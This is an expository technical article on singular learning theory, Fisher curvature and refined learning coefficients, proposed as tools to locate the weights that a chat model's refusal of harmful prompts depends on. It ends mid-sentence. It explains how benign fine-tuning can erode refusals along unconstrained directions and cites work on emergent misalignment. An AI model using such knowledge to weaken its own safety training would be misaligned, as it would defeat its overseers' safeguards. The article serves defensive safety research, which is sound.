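# Measuring Loss-Landscape Degeneracy on Harmful Prompts to Find the Weights Safety Behavior Depends On

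## Stiff and sloppy weight directions, and the learning coefficient

A neural network has a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the network does well on some body of data, but many nearby settings usually do almost equally well on the same data. Researchers call this loss-landscape degeneracy and measure it with tools from statistics and physics, mostly to learn how tightly the training data constrain a network or one of its parts. The mathematics doesn't require training data, so one could also apply these tools to the prompts that a chat model ought to refuse.

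A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) of a text, and chat systems are language models that developers have trained further to follow instructions. Part of that further training is safety training, in which developers train the model to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for instructions to build a weapon, by showing it examples of refusals or rewarding it for refusing. A small change to the weights can stop a model from refusing these requests while it still writes, codes and does arithmetic about as well as before. Benign fine-tuning, which is further training on harmless data such as a company's customer-service transcripts, can sometimes cause this by accident. It would be useful to know in advance which changes damage refusal but spare other abilities.

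### Loss, curvature and the Fisher matrix

A model's *d* weights can be treated as a single point *w* in a *d*-dimensional space. A change to the model is a step δ in some direction, and most directions change many weights at once. Training lowers the loss *L*(*w*), which for a language model is the negative log-probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the data. The gradient is the vector of the loss's slopes, one per weight, and training repeatedly steps in the opposite direction.

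At a minimum of the loss, the gradient is zero, and the shape of the loss depends on the Hessian *H*, the *d* × *d* matrix of second derivatives. A small step δ from the minimum raises the loss by about ½ δᵀ*H*δ. Each eigenvector of *H* is a direction in weight space, and its eigenvalue is the curvature along it. For the loss *w*₁² + 0.0001 *w*₂², the eigenvalues are 2 and 0.0002. A step of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.01 along the first weight, which is a stiff direction, and by one millionth along the second, which is a sloppy one.

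The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two sets of predictions without reference to a right answer. For distributions *p* and *q*, it is the average, under *p*, of log(*p*/*q*), which is zero if the two agree and positive otherwise. Suppose a weight change raises the probability that a model begins its answer to some prompt with a refusal from 0.5 to 0.6. The KL divergence from the old prediction to the new one is 0.0204. The Fisher matrix *F* approximates this number using only first derivatives of the predictions, through the formula KL ≈ ½ δᵀ*F*δ, where δ is the change in the parameters. If the only parameter is the probability itself, *F* is 1/(0.5 × 0.5) = 4, and the formula gives ½ × 4 × 0.1² = 0.02.

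Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, compared this quadratic formula with measured divergences in 11 language models of 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Over 99 measurements, the median ratio of measured to predicted divergence was 1.000, with a range from 0.948 to 1.224. Picozzi made small changes to activations (the values a network computes on a given input), not weights, so the result is encouraging but does not show that the formula holds for weight changes.

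Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, write the Hessian as the Fisher matrix plus a remainder that vanishes when the network's outputs fit the labels exactly. For the usual classification loss, the Fisher matrix is also the Hessian of a second loss, whose labels are the network's own outputs. The trained weights are an exact minimum of this second loss, so the Fisher matrix has no negative eigenvalues. This is useful for large models, whose weights may not be at a minimum of the ordinary loss on the text a researcher uses for measurement. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, estimated the Hessian spectrum of OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and found extremely large negative eigenvalues, which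 correspond to directions along which the loss curves downward. They call their plot of the spectrum only indicative because they do not know what OpenAI trained the model on.

### Where the words come from

The terms "stiff" and "sloppy" come from physicists who fitted models of living cells. Brown and colleagues built one such model, of how a growth factor sets off signals inside a rat cell line, and fitted its 48 parameters to 68 data points from 14 experiments. *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues, 2007) notes that the fit left every parameter uncertain by more than a factor of 50, yet the model gave usefully tight predictions, some of which experiments confirmed.

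To find out whether this was true of only one model, Gutenkunst and colleagues took 17 models from the literature, with between about ten and more than 200 parameters each. For each model, they computed the Hessian of the average squared change in its behavior as the parameters moved from their published values. Surfaces of equal change are then ellipsoids, and the width along each axis is proportional to one over the square root of the eigenvalue. Narrow axes are called stiff and broad ones sloppy. In all but one model, the eigenvalues spanned more than a factor of a million, so the broadest axis was over a thousand times as long as the narrowest. The eigenvalues were also spread about evenly on a logarithmic scale, so no natural cutoff separates the stiff directions from the sloppy ones. The axes seldom lined up with single parameters, so it is usually more useful to ask which combination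 of parameters matters than which single parameter does.

A simple case of this is a sum of decaying exponentials with unknown decay rates, the standard example in *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (Transtrum, Machta and colleagues, 2015). An observer who measures only the sum cannot recover the rates, because a decrease in one rate can make up for an increase in another. *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models* (2007) gives the contrasting example of fitting a plane to data, where the eigenvalues are all roughly the same size.

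Weights in a neural network can also compensate for each other. If every layer only multiplied its input by a matrix, one could multiply the first layer's weights by any invertible matrix and the next layer's by its inverse without changing the output. Real networks put a nonlinear function between the layers, which breaks most of these symmetries, but Kühn and Rosenow find that it breaks them only weakly, so the flat directions gain a little curvature and become sloppy. They tested this on an image classifier with 410,880 weights, after rescaling its inputs so that 100 directions of variation dominated. A linear stand-in for the network predicted 900 high-curvature directions (100 input directions times nine effective outputs), and the Hessian of the real network had about that many.

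The other 409,980 directions of the linear stand-in are of two kinds, and the difference matters for refusal. Along 383,232 of them, the function does not change on any input, so a step in such a direction cannot affect refusal or anything else. Along the remaining 26,748, the function changes, but only in response to kinds of input variation that are nearly absent from the rescaled data. If harmful requests are rare in the data used to measure a chat model, a direction of the second kind could seem to leave the loss unchanged and still alter the model's answers to those requests. This is an analogy from a small image network, and the proportions may not carry over.

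Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025), in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, emphasize the data more. They attribute sloppiness to the task and to the few directions of variation that dominate real images, text and sound. A lack of flexibility cannot be the cause, because deep networks can fit almost anything. The paper's mathematics covers only linear models. The two accounts seem compatible, since symmetries of the architecture would explain the directions that are free on all inputs, and the data would explain those that are free only on some.

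In language models, weights also interact across layers. Granziol and Juarev compared the full Hessian of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version that ignores interactions between layers. Applied to random directions, the simplified version had an average relative error of 0.94, and its results pointed only loosely in the same direction as the true ones (a cosine similarity of 0.31). A stiff direction can therefore span several layers, and a layer-by-layer search can miss part of it.

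### Counting directions by volume

Eigenvalues have two drawbacks as a measure of how constrained a model is. First, they depend on the choice of units. Transtrum and colleagues note that switching one rate constant from hertz to kilohertz rescales a row and a column of the Fisher matrix by a factor of 1,000 without changing the model's predictions. Similarly, in many networks, doubling the weights into a neuron and halving the weights out of it changes the curvature but not the function the network computes. Second, a zero eigenvalue is ambiguous. The loss *w*⁴ and a loss that does not depend on *w* both have zero curvature at *w* = 0, but only the second lets *w* change without affecting the loss.

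Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, deals with both problems. Classical statistics assumes a regular model, in which different parameters give different predictions and the Fisher matrix has no zero eigenvalues. Neural networks are singular: they violate these assumptions. Watanabe's theory therefore replaces curvature with volume. Let *K*(*w*) be the rise in loss above its value at the trained weights, and let vol(*K* < ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss has risen by less than ε. As ε goes to zero,

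vol(*K* < ε) ~ ε^λ,

up to a constant and sometimes a power of log(1/ε). The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). A lower λ means a more degenerate solution. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, give an equivalent definition: halve the allowed loss again and again, and λ is the number of bits that each halving costs in the limit, where one bit means a halving of the volume. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, stress that λ, unlike the usual measures of flatness, stays the same under smooth, invertible changes of coordinates.

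With a single weight between −1 and 1 one can work λ out by hand.

| Loss *K*(*w*) | Settings with *K* < ε | Length | λ | Length left after ε halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *w*² | −ε^(1/2) to ε^(1/2) | 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 71% |
| *w*⁴ | −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4) | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 84% |
| 0 (unused weight) | −1 to 1 | 2 | 0 | 100% |

If the loss is a sum of such terms, each in a different weight, the exponents add. A model whose *d* directions are all quadratic has λ = *d*/2, the classical value for a regular model. Each direction that is quartic or unused instead of quadratic lowers λ.

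*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a model with two weights and the loss *K*(*u*,*v*) = (*u*+*v*)². Both weights are in use, since changing either one alone from a minimum raises the loss. But raising *u* and lowering *v* by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so the two weights are under only one constraint. The settings with *K* < ε form a strip along the line *u* = −*v*, and the strip's width is proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. The Hessian would work equally well here, since its eigenvalues are 4 along (1,1) and 0 along (1,−1).

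Counting curved directions is less useful for *K*(*a*,*b*) = *a*²*b*², which Levine (2026) works through in *Math for AI Safety*. Every second derivative is zero at the origin, so the count is zero. But the low-loss region is a thin cross around the two axes, with an area of order ε^(1/2) log(1/ε), so λ is again 1/2. Each weight can vary freely only while the other stays at zero, which a list of separate directions cannot express.

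The limit ε → 0 hides sloppiness. In the earlier loss *w*₁² + 0.0001 *w*₂², both directions are quadratic, so λ is exactly 1, as if neither were sloppy. But if both weights stay between −1 and 1 and the allowed loss is 0.01, the second weight can go anywhere in its range, and the volume shrinks as though λ were 1/2. The second constraint matters only once ε falls below 0.0001. Sloppiness and strict degeneracy are thus different properties. *The limitations of model-based experimental design and parameter estimation in sloppy systems* (2016) makes a similar distinction between sloppy models, whose eigenvalues spread over many orders of magnitude, and unidentifiable ones, whose eigenvalues are small. Any practical estimate of λ uses a finite ε, so it picks up both properties. Ji and colleagues write that, near a trained network, any such estimate is a function of the Fisher matrix plus corrections,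 and that one has to compute both to learn whether the theory adds anything to plain curvature.

### Stiff on which data

Each of these quantities depends on the data through the loss. Gutenkunst and colleagues note that, in biology, even the same model would not have a sloppy spectrum if experiments measured every parameter separately. *Optimization and variability can coexist* (2025) shows this dependence on data in a network of about 270,000 weights. When the researchers shuffled the training labels, the network could still fit them perfectly, but moderate and large eigenvalues now became more common over training, and the very smallest became less common. Wang and Murfet state more generally that λ changes at each minimum when the data distribution changes.

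Brown's cell model predicted well even though its parameters were loosely constrained. According to Transtrum and colleagues, this kind of success requires the predictions to depend on the same stiff parameter combinations as the data. Refusal may fail this condition. Suppose a model has two weights, both zero after training, with a loss of (*u*+*v*)² on ordinary text and (*u*−*v*)² on harmful prompts. Benign fine-tuning then adds a task on which the model does best at *u* = 0.1. The weights can move to (0.1, −0.1) without raising the loss on ordinary text. The loss on harmful prompts rises from 0 to 0.04, and neither the new task nor the ordinary text provides a gradient to oppose this increase. If the loss on harmful prompts were also (*u*+*v*)², every step that preserved general ability would preserve refusal too. Only measurements on harmful prompts can show how closely real models resemble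 either case. One way to attempt them is with the data-refined LLC, which is λ for the loss on a chosen set of data.

λ does not show which weight direction is constrained. It is 1/2 for both losses in the example, though the stiff direction is (1,1) in one and (1,−1) in the other. The eigenvectors of the Fisher matrix do distinguish the two. Levine describes work by Arditi and colleagues, who found that a single direction in activation space controls refusal in several publicly released chat models. Adding it makes the model refuse, and subtracting it makes the model comply. This finding doesn't help much in locating the constraint, because the direction is among the values the network computes on a prompt, and many different weight changes could weaken it. Knowing the direction does not by itself show which of those changes ordinary training data would leave unopposed.

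## Restricting the learning coefficient to chosen data and chosen weights

So far λ has covered all of a model's weights, but a chat model's refusals may depend on only a few of them. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) narrows the definition by letting only some of the weights vary and computing the loss on chosen data.

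### The refined definition

Pick a component of the model, meaning any set *V* of its weights. It could be a single attention head, a part of the network that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Hold all the other weights at their trained values. Then pick a data distribution *q*′, which need not be the training distribution *q*. Let vol(*t*) be the volume of nearby settings of the component's weights for which the loss on *q*′ has risen by less than *t*. The refined coefficient is

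λ(*V*, *q*′) = −lim log₂[vol(*t*/2) / vol(*t*)] as *t* → 0.

This is the same exponent as before, written as the number of additional bits that each halving of the allowed loss requires. Wang and colleagues call the result the weight-refined LLC when *V* is one component and the data are the training data, and the data-refined LLC when *V* is the whole model and the data are not the training data. One can also apply both restrictions together.

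The rest of this section uses the example of a model with two weights, *u* and *v*, both zero after training. The loss on ordinary data has curvature 10 in *u* and doesn't depend on *v*, so it rises by ½ × 10 × *u*², or 5*u*². The loss on harmful prompts has the same curvature in *v* and doesn't depend on *u*, so it rises by 5*v*². The data-refined LLC is 1/2 on either data set, because each loss depends on only one weight. The coefficient for *v* alone is 0 on ordinary data and 1/2 on harmful prompts, so a researcher who measured *v* only on ordinary data would miss its effect on harmful prompts.

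### From volumes to an average loss

Nobody can measure these volumes directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, estimate λ from an average loss instead. They draw random weight settings *w* near the trained weights *w*\* from the local posterior, a distribution with density proportional to

exp(−*n*β *L*ₙ(*w*) − (γ/2)‖*w* − *w*\*‖²),

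and compute

λ̂ = *n*β (E[*L*ₙ(*w*)] − *L*ₙ(*w*\*)).

Here *L*ₙ is the average loss on *n* examples, and E is the average over the draws. The estimate is small if typical nearby settings have almost the same loss as the trained ones.

The inverse temperature β sets how strongly the distribution favors low loss. It always appears multiplied by *n*, so in practice only the product *n*β matters. The localization strength γ pulls the draws back toward the trained weights. This pull replaces the small ball around *w*\* in the exact theory, because samplers have trouble enforcing a hard boundary. Both settings keep the measurement local, and Cullen and colleagues warn that if *n*β is too small, the draws may cross into a different basin of the loss and no longer describe the trained model.

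The factor *n*β in front follows from the volume law. Under that law, the volume of settings whose loss has risen by less than ε is proportional to ε^λ. If we ignore γ, a rise of ε among the draws then has probability density proportional to ε^(λ−1) exp(−*n*βε). This is a gamma distribution with mean λ/(*n*β), so multiplying the average rise by *n*β gives λ.

Lau and colleagues set β = 1/log *n*, following a theorem of Watanabe's. For a million examples, that makes *n*β about 72,000, but in practice researchers use much smaller values. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, report *n*β = 10 and γ = 300 for Pythia-6.9B, an open language model with 6.9 billion weights. Wang and colleagues use *n*β = 30 and γ = 200 for a model with about 3 million. The theorem also covers any fixed multiple of 1/log *n*, and Chen and Murfet explain that the sampler,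 SGLD, behaves better at other temperatures than at the original one. But the theorem concerns the limit of large *n*, and we can't assume that *n*β = 10 is close to that limit.

For the refined version, Wang and colleagues vary only the weights in *V* and use examples from *q*′ both to draw the weight settings and to average the loss. SGLD adds errors, so the rest of this section describes what the estimator would give with perfect draws.

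### Counting curvature and summing it

For a quadratic loss one can work the estimate out exactly. Ji and colleagues write τ for *n*β and *r* for the typical distance that the localization term allows each weight to move, so γ = 1/*r*². Take one direction with curvature μ, along which a step *x* raises the loss by ½μ*x*². The local posterior along it is a bell curve with variance 1/(τμ + 1/*r*²). The average rise in loss is ½μ times that variance, and multiplying by τ gives the direction's share of the estimate. Summed over all directions, the estimate is

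λ̂ = ½ Σ τ*r*²μ / (1 + τ*r*²μ).

Each term lies between 0 and 1/2, and how close it is to either end depends on how μ compares with 1/(τ*r*²), which equals γ/(*n*β).

| Curvature μ, as a multiple of 1/(τ*r*²) | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.045 |
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.455 |
| 100 | 0.495 |

So the estimate is roughly half the number of directions with curvature above 1/(τ*r*²). The cutoff is gradual, so a direction counts almost in full only when its curvature is about ten times the threshold or more. In the example, at τ*r*² = 100, the threshold is 0.01. The curvature of *u* on ordinary data is a thousand times that, so *u* contributes 0.4995.

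The Fisher trace, a common summary of curvature, is the sum of the Fisher matrix's eigenvalues, and it can rank components differently from the learning coefficient estimate. Suppose one component has a single direction of curvature 100, and another has 100 directions of curvature 1 each. Both have a trace of 100, but at τ*r*² = 100 the estimate is 0.50 for the first and 49.5 for the second. If training doubles every curvature, both traces double, while each estimate changes by less than one percent.

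Whether the trace or the count is more useful depends on the question. If a random disturbance moves all the weights by similar small amounts, the expected rise in loss is proportional to the trace. The count is closer to the number of independent ways to damage the behavior, but it shows little about how bad the damage would be. Ji and colleagues give an extreme case, a model with one weight θ, trained to 1, whose output has mean *s*θ and unit variance. Its λ is 1/2 for every positive *s*, but setting θ to zero changes the output distribution by a KL divergence of *s*²/2, which can take any positive value. By analogy, safety training could make a model refuse much more firmly without changing the learning coefficient, if it only steepened directions that were already included in the count.

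The two measures also become proportional at some settings. When τ*r*²μ is small for every direction, the denominators are all close to 1, and the estimate is about ½τ*r*² times the trace. Ji and colleagues measured where this approximation breaks down in Pythia-1B, a smaller model of the same family. They computed the Fisher eigenvalues of its 144 components (attention heads, and the blocks called MLPs that process each token position separately) on a bracket-closing task, then divided the formula's estimate by the value it would have if every denominator were 1. The median ratio was about 1 up to τ*r*² = 10, then fell to 0.58 at 1,000, 0.28 at 10,000 and 0.04 at a million.

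The estimate kept growing as τ*r*² rose from 10,000 to a million, roughly as the 0.6 power of τ*r*², because the eigenvalues have no gap in which to put a cutoff. The models of living cells also lacked such a gap. An estimated LLC is therefore a count of the directions above a stated threshold, and it means little without *n*β and γ. Wang and colleagues had to change *n*β from 23 to 30 between some measurements, and they suspect this slightly shifted when the coefficient rose and fell during training.

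### Rare data and the threshold

Suppose that harmful prompts are one part in 10,000 of a mixture with ordinary data. The loss on the mixture is the weighted average of the two losses, so *u* has curvature 9.999 and *v* has curvature 0.001. At τ*r*² = 100, *u* still contributes 0.4995, but *v* is at a tenth of the threshold and contributes only 0.045. On harmful prompts alone, *v* contributes 0.4995, about eleven times as much, though the weights are the same.

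| τ*r*² | *v* on the mixture | *v* on harmful prompts alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (*n*β = 30, γ = 200) | 0.000075 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.045 | 0.4995 |
| 10,000 | 0.455 | 0.5000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.4995 | 0.5000 |

If a share *p* of the data constrains a direction and the rest does not, the loss on the mixture has *p* times the curvature in that direction that the loss on the rare data alone has. For that direction, measuring on the rare data alone is therefore equivalent to measuring on the mixture with *n*β raised by a factor of 1/*p*, which is 10,000 here.

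Choosing the data raises the curvature of the relevant directions and leaves the threshold unchanged. Raising *n*β and keeping the mixture would instead lower the threshold for all directions. This could make sampling harder, since researchers chose low values of *n*β to keep SGLD well behaved. It would also inflate the estimate. At the growth rate in Pythia-1B, lowering the threshold by a factor of 100 multiplies the estimate by about 16, and most of the new directions would presumably be unrelated to harmful prompts.

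Dilution can also happen within a text. One of the losses that Ji and colleagues use counts only closing brackets but averages over all token positions. Texts with fewer closing brackets therefore have a smaller average loss, which changes the estimate. A loss on refusals would have the same problem if the first few words determined whether the model refused but the loss was averaged over a long answer.

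Chen and Murfet prove a more general result of this kind. They break the statistics of text down into patterns called modes and rank them by strength, which for a two-token phrase is the square root of its probability. Deleting the weak modes gives a simplified data distribution. Their theorem bounds the difference between the LLC estimates on the true and simplified data, provided that the model's log-probabilities and their gradients are nearly insensitive to the difference between the two distributions. The bound grows with *n*β, so they describe the inverse temperature β as controlling resolution, with rarer phrases starting to affect the estimate as β increases.

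The theorem has a restrictive condition. A constant *M*, which limits how fast the gradient can change from one weight setting to another, must be less than γ/(*n*β). For Chen and Murfet's settings on Pythia-6.9B, this means *M* < 30. They found no estimates of *M* for large transformers (the architecture of most language models), but they cite an image network with 270,000 weights whose largest Hessian eigenvalue was about 150. Since no curvature in the region can exceed *M*, the condition also puts every direction below the counting threshold. In the quadratic case, each direction would contribute less than 1/4, and the estimate would be closer to a sum of curvatures than to a count. The theorem therefore supports the idea that estimates miss rare patterns, but it covers only some of the settings of interest.

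### What happens in the exact limit

Dilution affects the estimate of λ but not λ itself, because neither dilution nor sloppiness changes the exact limit. *From Global to Local* (2025) explains that when no direction is flat, the low-loss volume is proportional to |det *H*|^(−1/2) ε^(*d*/2), where *H* is the Hessian and *d* is the number of weights. Curvature changes only the factor |det *H*|^(−1/2), while λ is the exponent *d*/2. In the example, the rarity of harmful prompts makes the low-loss region a hundred times larger than if *v* had the full curvature of 10, but λ is 1 in both cases.

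The same holds for losses that are not quadratic. Hayashi and Watanabe (2016), in *Upper Bound of Bayesian Generalization Error in Non-Negative Matrix Factorization*, use two general properties of the learning coefficient. Multiplying a loss by a positive constant does not change its coefficient, and a loss that is larger everywhere cannot have a smaller coefficient. The first property means that a share of one in a billion affects the coefficient as much as a share of one half. Ji and colleagues similarly conclude that two distributions over the same inputs have the same exact coefficient if the probabilities they assign to each input differ by at most some fixed factor, though the estimates can differ. In the example, a mixture with equal parts ordinary and harmful data has λ = 1, as does the mixture with one part in 10,000, but at τ*r*² = 100 their estimates are 0.998 and 0.545, respectively.

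An inequality between a mixture and its parts also follows. It is a deduction from the definitions, not an experimental finding. Assume that the trained weights are a local minimum of both the ordinary loss and the loss on harmful prompts, and write *K* for the rise of each loss above its value there. Both rises are then zero or positive nearby. With a share *p* of harmful prompts,

*K*(mixture) = (1 − *p*) *K*(ordinary) + *p* *K*(harmful) ≥ *p* *K*(harmful).

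Any weight setting with *K*(mixture) < ε therefore has *K*(harmful) < ε/*p*, so the first set of settings lies inside the second and cannot have a larger volume. As ε shrinks, the first volume scales as ε^λ(mixture) and the second as a constant times ε^λ(harmful), up to logarithmic factors. If λ(mixture) were smaller than λ(harmful), the first volume would eventually exceed the second, which is impossible. So λ(harmful) ≤ λ(mixture). The same argument holds if only one component's weights may vary.

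This affects how to read a higher estimate on a subset of the data. Wang and colleagues expected induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, to have a higher coefficient on code than on the training text because code is so repetitive, and their estimates agreed. But the training text came from the Pile, a large public collection that includes source code. If the weights were at a minimum on both, the exact coefficient could not be higher on the kind of code that the training text contained. A likely explanation is that repetition is more common in code, so the same directions have more curvature there, and more of them rise toward or past the threshold, which was 6.7 at those settings. The heads may well have specialized in the way Wang and colleagues describe, but if this explanation is right, the higher estimate reflects steeper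 constraints rather than additional ones.

Wang and colleagues do not vouch for the absolute size of their estimates, but they are more confident in the order, so they expect a head with a higher estimate than another to have a higher true coefficient too. The order is less reliable when the estimates come from different data sets. If the example model had ten weights like *v* instead of one, the exact coefficient would be 5.5 on the mixture and 5 on harmful prompts, but the estimates at τ*r*² = 100 would be in the reverse order, at 0.95 and 5.0.

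An imperfect fit can also produce a higher estimate on a subset. The inequality assumes that the trained weights are at a minimum on both kinds of data, which is often untrue of large models. Ji and colleagues work out the estimate when the true minimum along a direction lies a distance *b* from the trained weights. For a direction of curvature 1 with τ = 100 and *r* = 1, a perfect fit gives 0.495. With *b* = 0.1, the estimate is about −0.005, so the direction seems to be free when it is well above the threshold. Moving to the true minimum would lower the loss by only 0.005. As a rule of thumb, the estimate drops by nearly τ times the amount by which a small move could still lower the loss.

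*Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) also interprets negative estimates as a sign that the sampler found a substantial volume of weight settings with lower loss than the trained ones. A negative value makes the problem visible, but an estimate that dropped from 40 to 25 for the same reason would still look plausible. If the model fits refusals well and ordinary text badly, the refusals will look less degenerate by comparison. Ji and colleagues avoid this by measuring the KL divergence from the trained model's own predictions. This divergence has its minimum at the trained weights on every input, so the condition for the inequality holds automatically.

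### From a number to a place in the network

Even on restricted data, λ does not identify a direction. In the example, the data-refined LLC is 1/2 on both data sets, and it would still be 1/2 on both if harmful prompts constrained *u* instead of *v*. Measuring the LLC on a mixture of the two data sets distinguishes these cases, because it is 1 when the directions are separate and 1/2 when they are shared. For quadratic losses, the LLC on the mixture exceeds the LLC on ordinary data by half the number of directions that only harmful prompts constrain. But in a real model this would be a small difference between two large, noisy estimates, and it still would not identify a direction.

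Researchers scan for the weights a behavior depends on by computing the weight-refined LLC of each component and looking for high values on the data of interest. Wang and colleagues did this for the 16 attention heads of their model, and Ji and colleagues for the 144 components of Pythia-1B. In the example, a scan on harmful prompts gives 0 for *u* and 1/2 for *v*. The scan gives the right answer here because the constraint lies along a single weight.

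Constraints that involve several components are harder to find by scanning components separately. If the loss on harmful prompts is (*u* − *v*)², such a scan flags both weights but doesn't show that they can move together without changing the loss. For quadratic losses, Ji and colleagues prove that the estimate for a group of components is at most the sum of the separate estimates, with equality when the components do not interact. A group estimate far below the sum is a sign that the components share constraints. For the eight heads in the first layer of Pythia-1B, the group estimate was 5.8% below the sum.

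Backup parts cause the opposite error. Ji and colleagues consider a model with output *a* + *b* − *ab*, trained to *a* = *b* = 1. The output stays at 1 if either weight is set to zero but falls to 0 if both are. Each weight alone has a learning coefficient of 0, while the pair has 1/2. If two heads could each trigger a refusal without the other, a scan of single heads might miss both. Finding them would then require scanning pairs, and 144 components make 10,296 pairs.

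Freezing the other weights can also change the exponent itself. For the loss (*y* + *x*²)², the full model has λ = 1/2. Fixing *y* at zero reduces the loss to *x*⁴, which has λ = 1/4 and no curvature at its minimum, so the Fisher matrix is zero there.

A successful scan can still leave many thousands of weights to search within a component such as an attention head. After a rotation of the coordinates, *V* could be a single direction, and the refined coefficient would then show whether harmful prompts constrain it. That direction must be chosen first, and the obvious candidates are the stiff eigenvectors of the Fisher matrix on the same prompts.

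## Choosing the prompts and the loss for a safety behavior

The Fisher matrix and the refined coefficient both require a loss, and it is not obvious which one to use for refusal. In ordinary text, the right answer at each position is the next token, but a harmful prompt has no single right answer because a model can refuse it in thousands of ways. A researcher also usually wants to know whether the model refused, not how it phrased the refusal.

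### The minimum that may not be there

Wang and colleagues define the refined coefficient only for trained weights that are at a local minimum of the loss on the chosen data. They say there is no clear way to check this condition in practice.

The trained weights may not be at a minimum of the loss on harmful prompts, because training lowers the average loss over all the data. At a minimum of that average, the gradients on different parts of the data cancel, but none of them has to be zero. If harmful prompts make up one part in 10,000 of the data, the gradient on them is 9,999 times as large as the gradient on everything else and points the opposite way. A slope of 0.001 on ordinary data, too small to notice easily, can therefore balance a slope of about 10 on harmful prompts.

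Even a small misfit can then make the estimate negative. At *n*β = 30 and γ = 200, a direction with curvature 10 on harmful prompts contributes 0.30 if the weights are exactly at the minimum for those prompts. If the minimum is 0.1 away along that direction, the contribution is −0.96, by Ji and colleagues' formula for a displaced minimum.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) reports negative estimates of this sort in a small network, where the sampler had moved to a state with lower loss. For their more careful estimates, the researchers discarded every run in which more than 5% of the draws had a lower loss than the starting point. That rule suits a sampler that occasionally escapes from a true minimum. It would help less on harmful prompts if the trained weights sit on a slope, because there would be lower losses right next to the starting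 point and the rule might discard most runs.

### Three losses for refusal

The simplest loss is cross-entropy on written refusals, which is the negative log-probability the model gives to a refusal written for each prompt. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) compute their safety Fisher from the gradients of such log-probabilities in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. The drawback is that this loss depends on the wording of the refusal as well as the decision to refuse. Suppose a model refuses a prompt 99% of the time but gives the refusal in the data set a probability of only 5%, because it usually phrases its refusals differently. The loss is −log 0.05, or about 3.0, of which the decision to refuse accounts for only −log 0.99, or about 0.01. Learning the data set's phrasing would lower the loss a lot without making the model safer, so the trained weights are probably well away from a minimum of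 this loss.

One can avoid this by using the model's own predictions as the right answers. In interpretability, this idea comes from Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their behavioral loss is the squared distance between the outputs of a changed network and those of the original, averaged over the training inputs. For language models they suggest using the KL divergence instead, which gives the own-prediction loss that Ji and colleagues use. This loss is guaranteed to have a minimum at the trained weights.

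Bushnaq and colleagues also made the change because two networks can compute different functions and still have the same average loss, so an ordinary loss can't distinguish them. For example, a weight change might make a model refuse requests about explosives more firmly and requests about fraud less firmly. The average loss on refusals could stay the same, but the own-prediction loss would rise. Scherlis and Belrose (2025) prefer KL divergence for similar reasons in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, where they measure the volume of weight settings that behave like a trained network.

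The behavioral coefficient can be lower than the ordinary one, although Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that it is at least as high because preserving every output is harder than preserving the average loss. For example, suppose a network outputs *w*² when the target is −1. Its squared error is at a minimum at *w* = 0 and rises from there as 2*w*² + *w*⁴, so λ is 1/2. The behavioral loss is *w*⁴, so its λ is 1/4. The ordinary loss rises faster near *w* = 0 because the network cannot reach the target, and the remaining error produces the 2*w*² term.

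Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, used the own-prediction loss on a chat model with 14 billion weights. Training such a model on narrow bad advice, for example about medicine, can make it misbehave on unrelated questions. One possible explanation is that the original model has a flat direction along which it can change in this way without raising the loss. Nadaf took eight weight directions from versions that misbehaved after such training and moved the original model along each in steps of increasing size. The divergence grew as the 2.001 power of the step size, compared with 2.002 for random directions. A degenerate direction would have given an exponent clearly above 2. Total curvature was about 6.9 times that of the random directions. So the directions that change the model's character were stiff, at least in this model and on the 64 reference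 texts used.

The own-prediction loss is also sensitive to wording. If a model begins its refusals with "I can't" and "I cannot" equally often, a weight change that shifts the split to 90% and 10% gives a divergence of 0.51. That is more than the 0.46 from a change that lowers the probability of refusing from 0.99 to 0.60, computed over just refusing and complying, even though only the second change is harmful. Grouping the possible answers into refusals and compliance before computing the divergence removes this effect, but someone has to decide which answers go in which group. The loss also penalizes any change from the model's current behavior. If the model already complies with a fifth of the harmful prompts, a weight change that fixes this counts as damage.

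A third option is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful prompts that get an unsafe answer, which is the score people care about. Guo and colleagues report it using a second language model to judge each answer. If the tested model always gives its most probable answer, a tiny weight change usually alters no answers. The ASR is then constant around the trained weights and jumps somewhere further out. Its gradient, Hessian and λ are therefore all zero at the trained weights, whether the jump is near or far.

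Sampling the answers at random smooths out the jumps, because the probability of each answer varies smoothly with the weights. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, define a learning coefficient for expected reward, and they use the identity

∇E[*r*] = E[*r* ∇log *q*],

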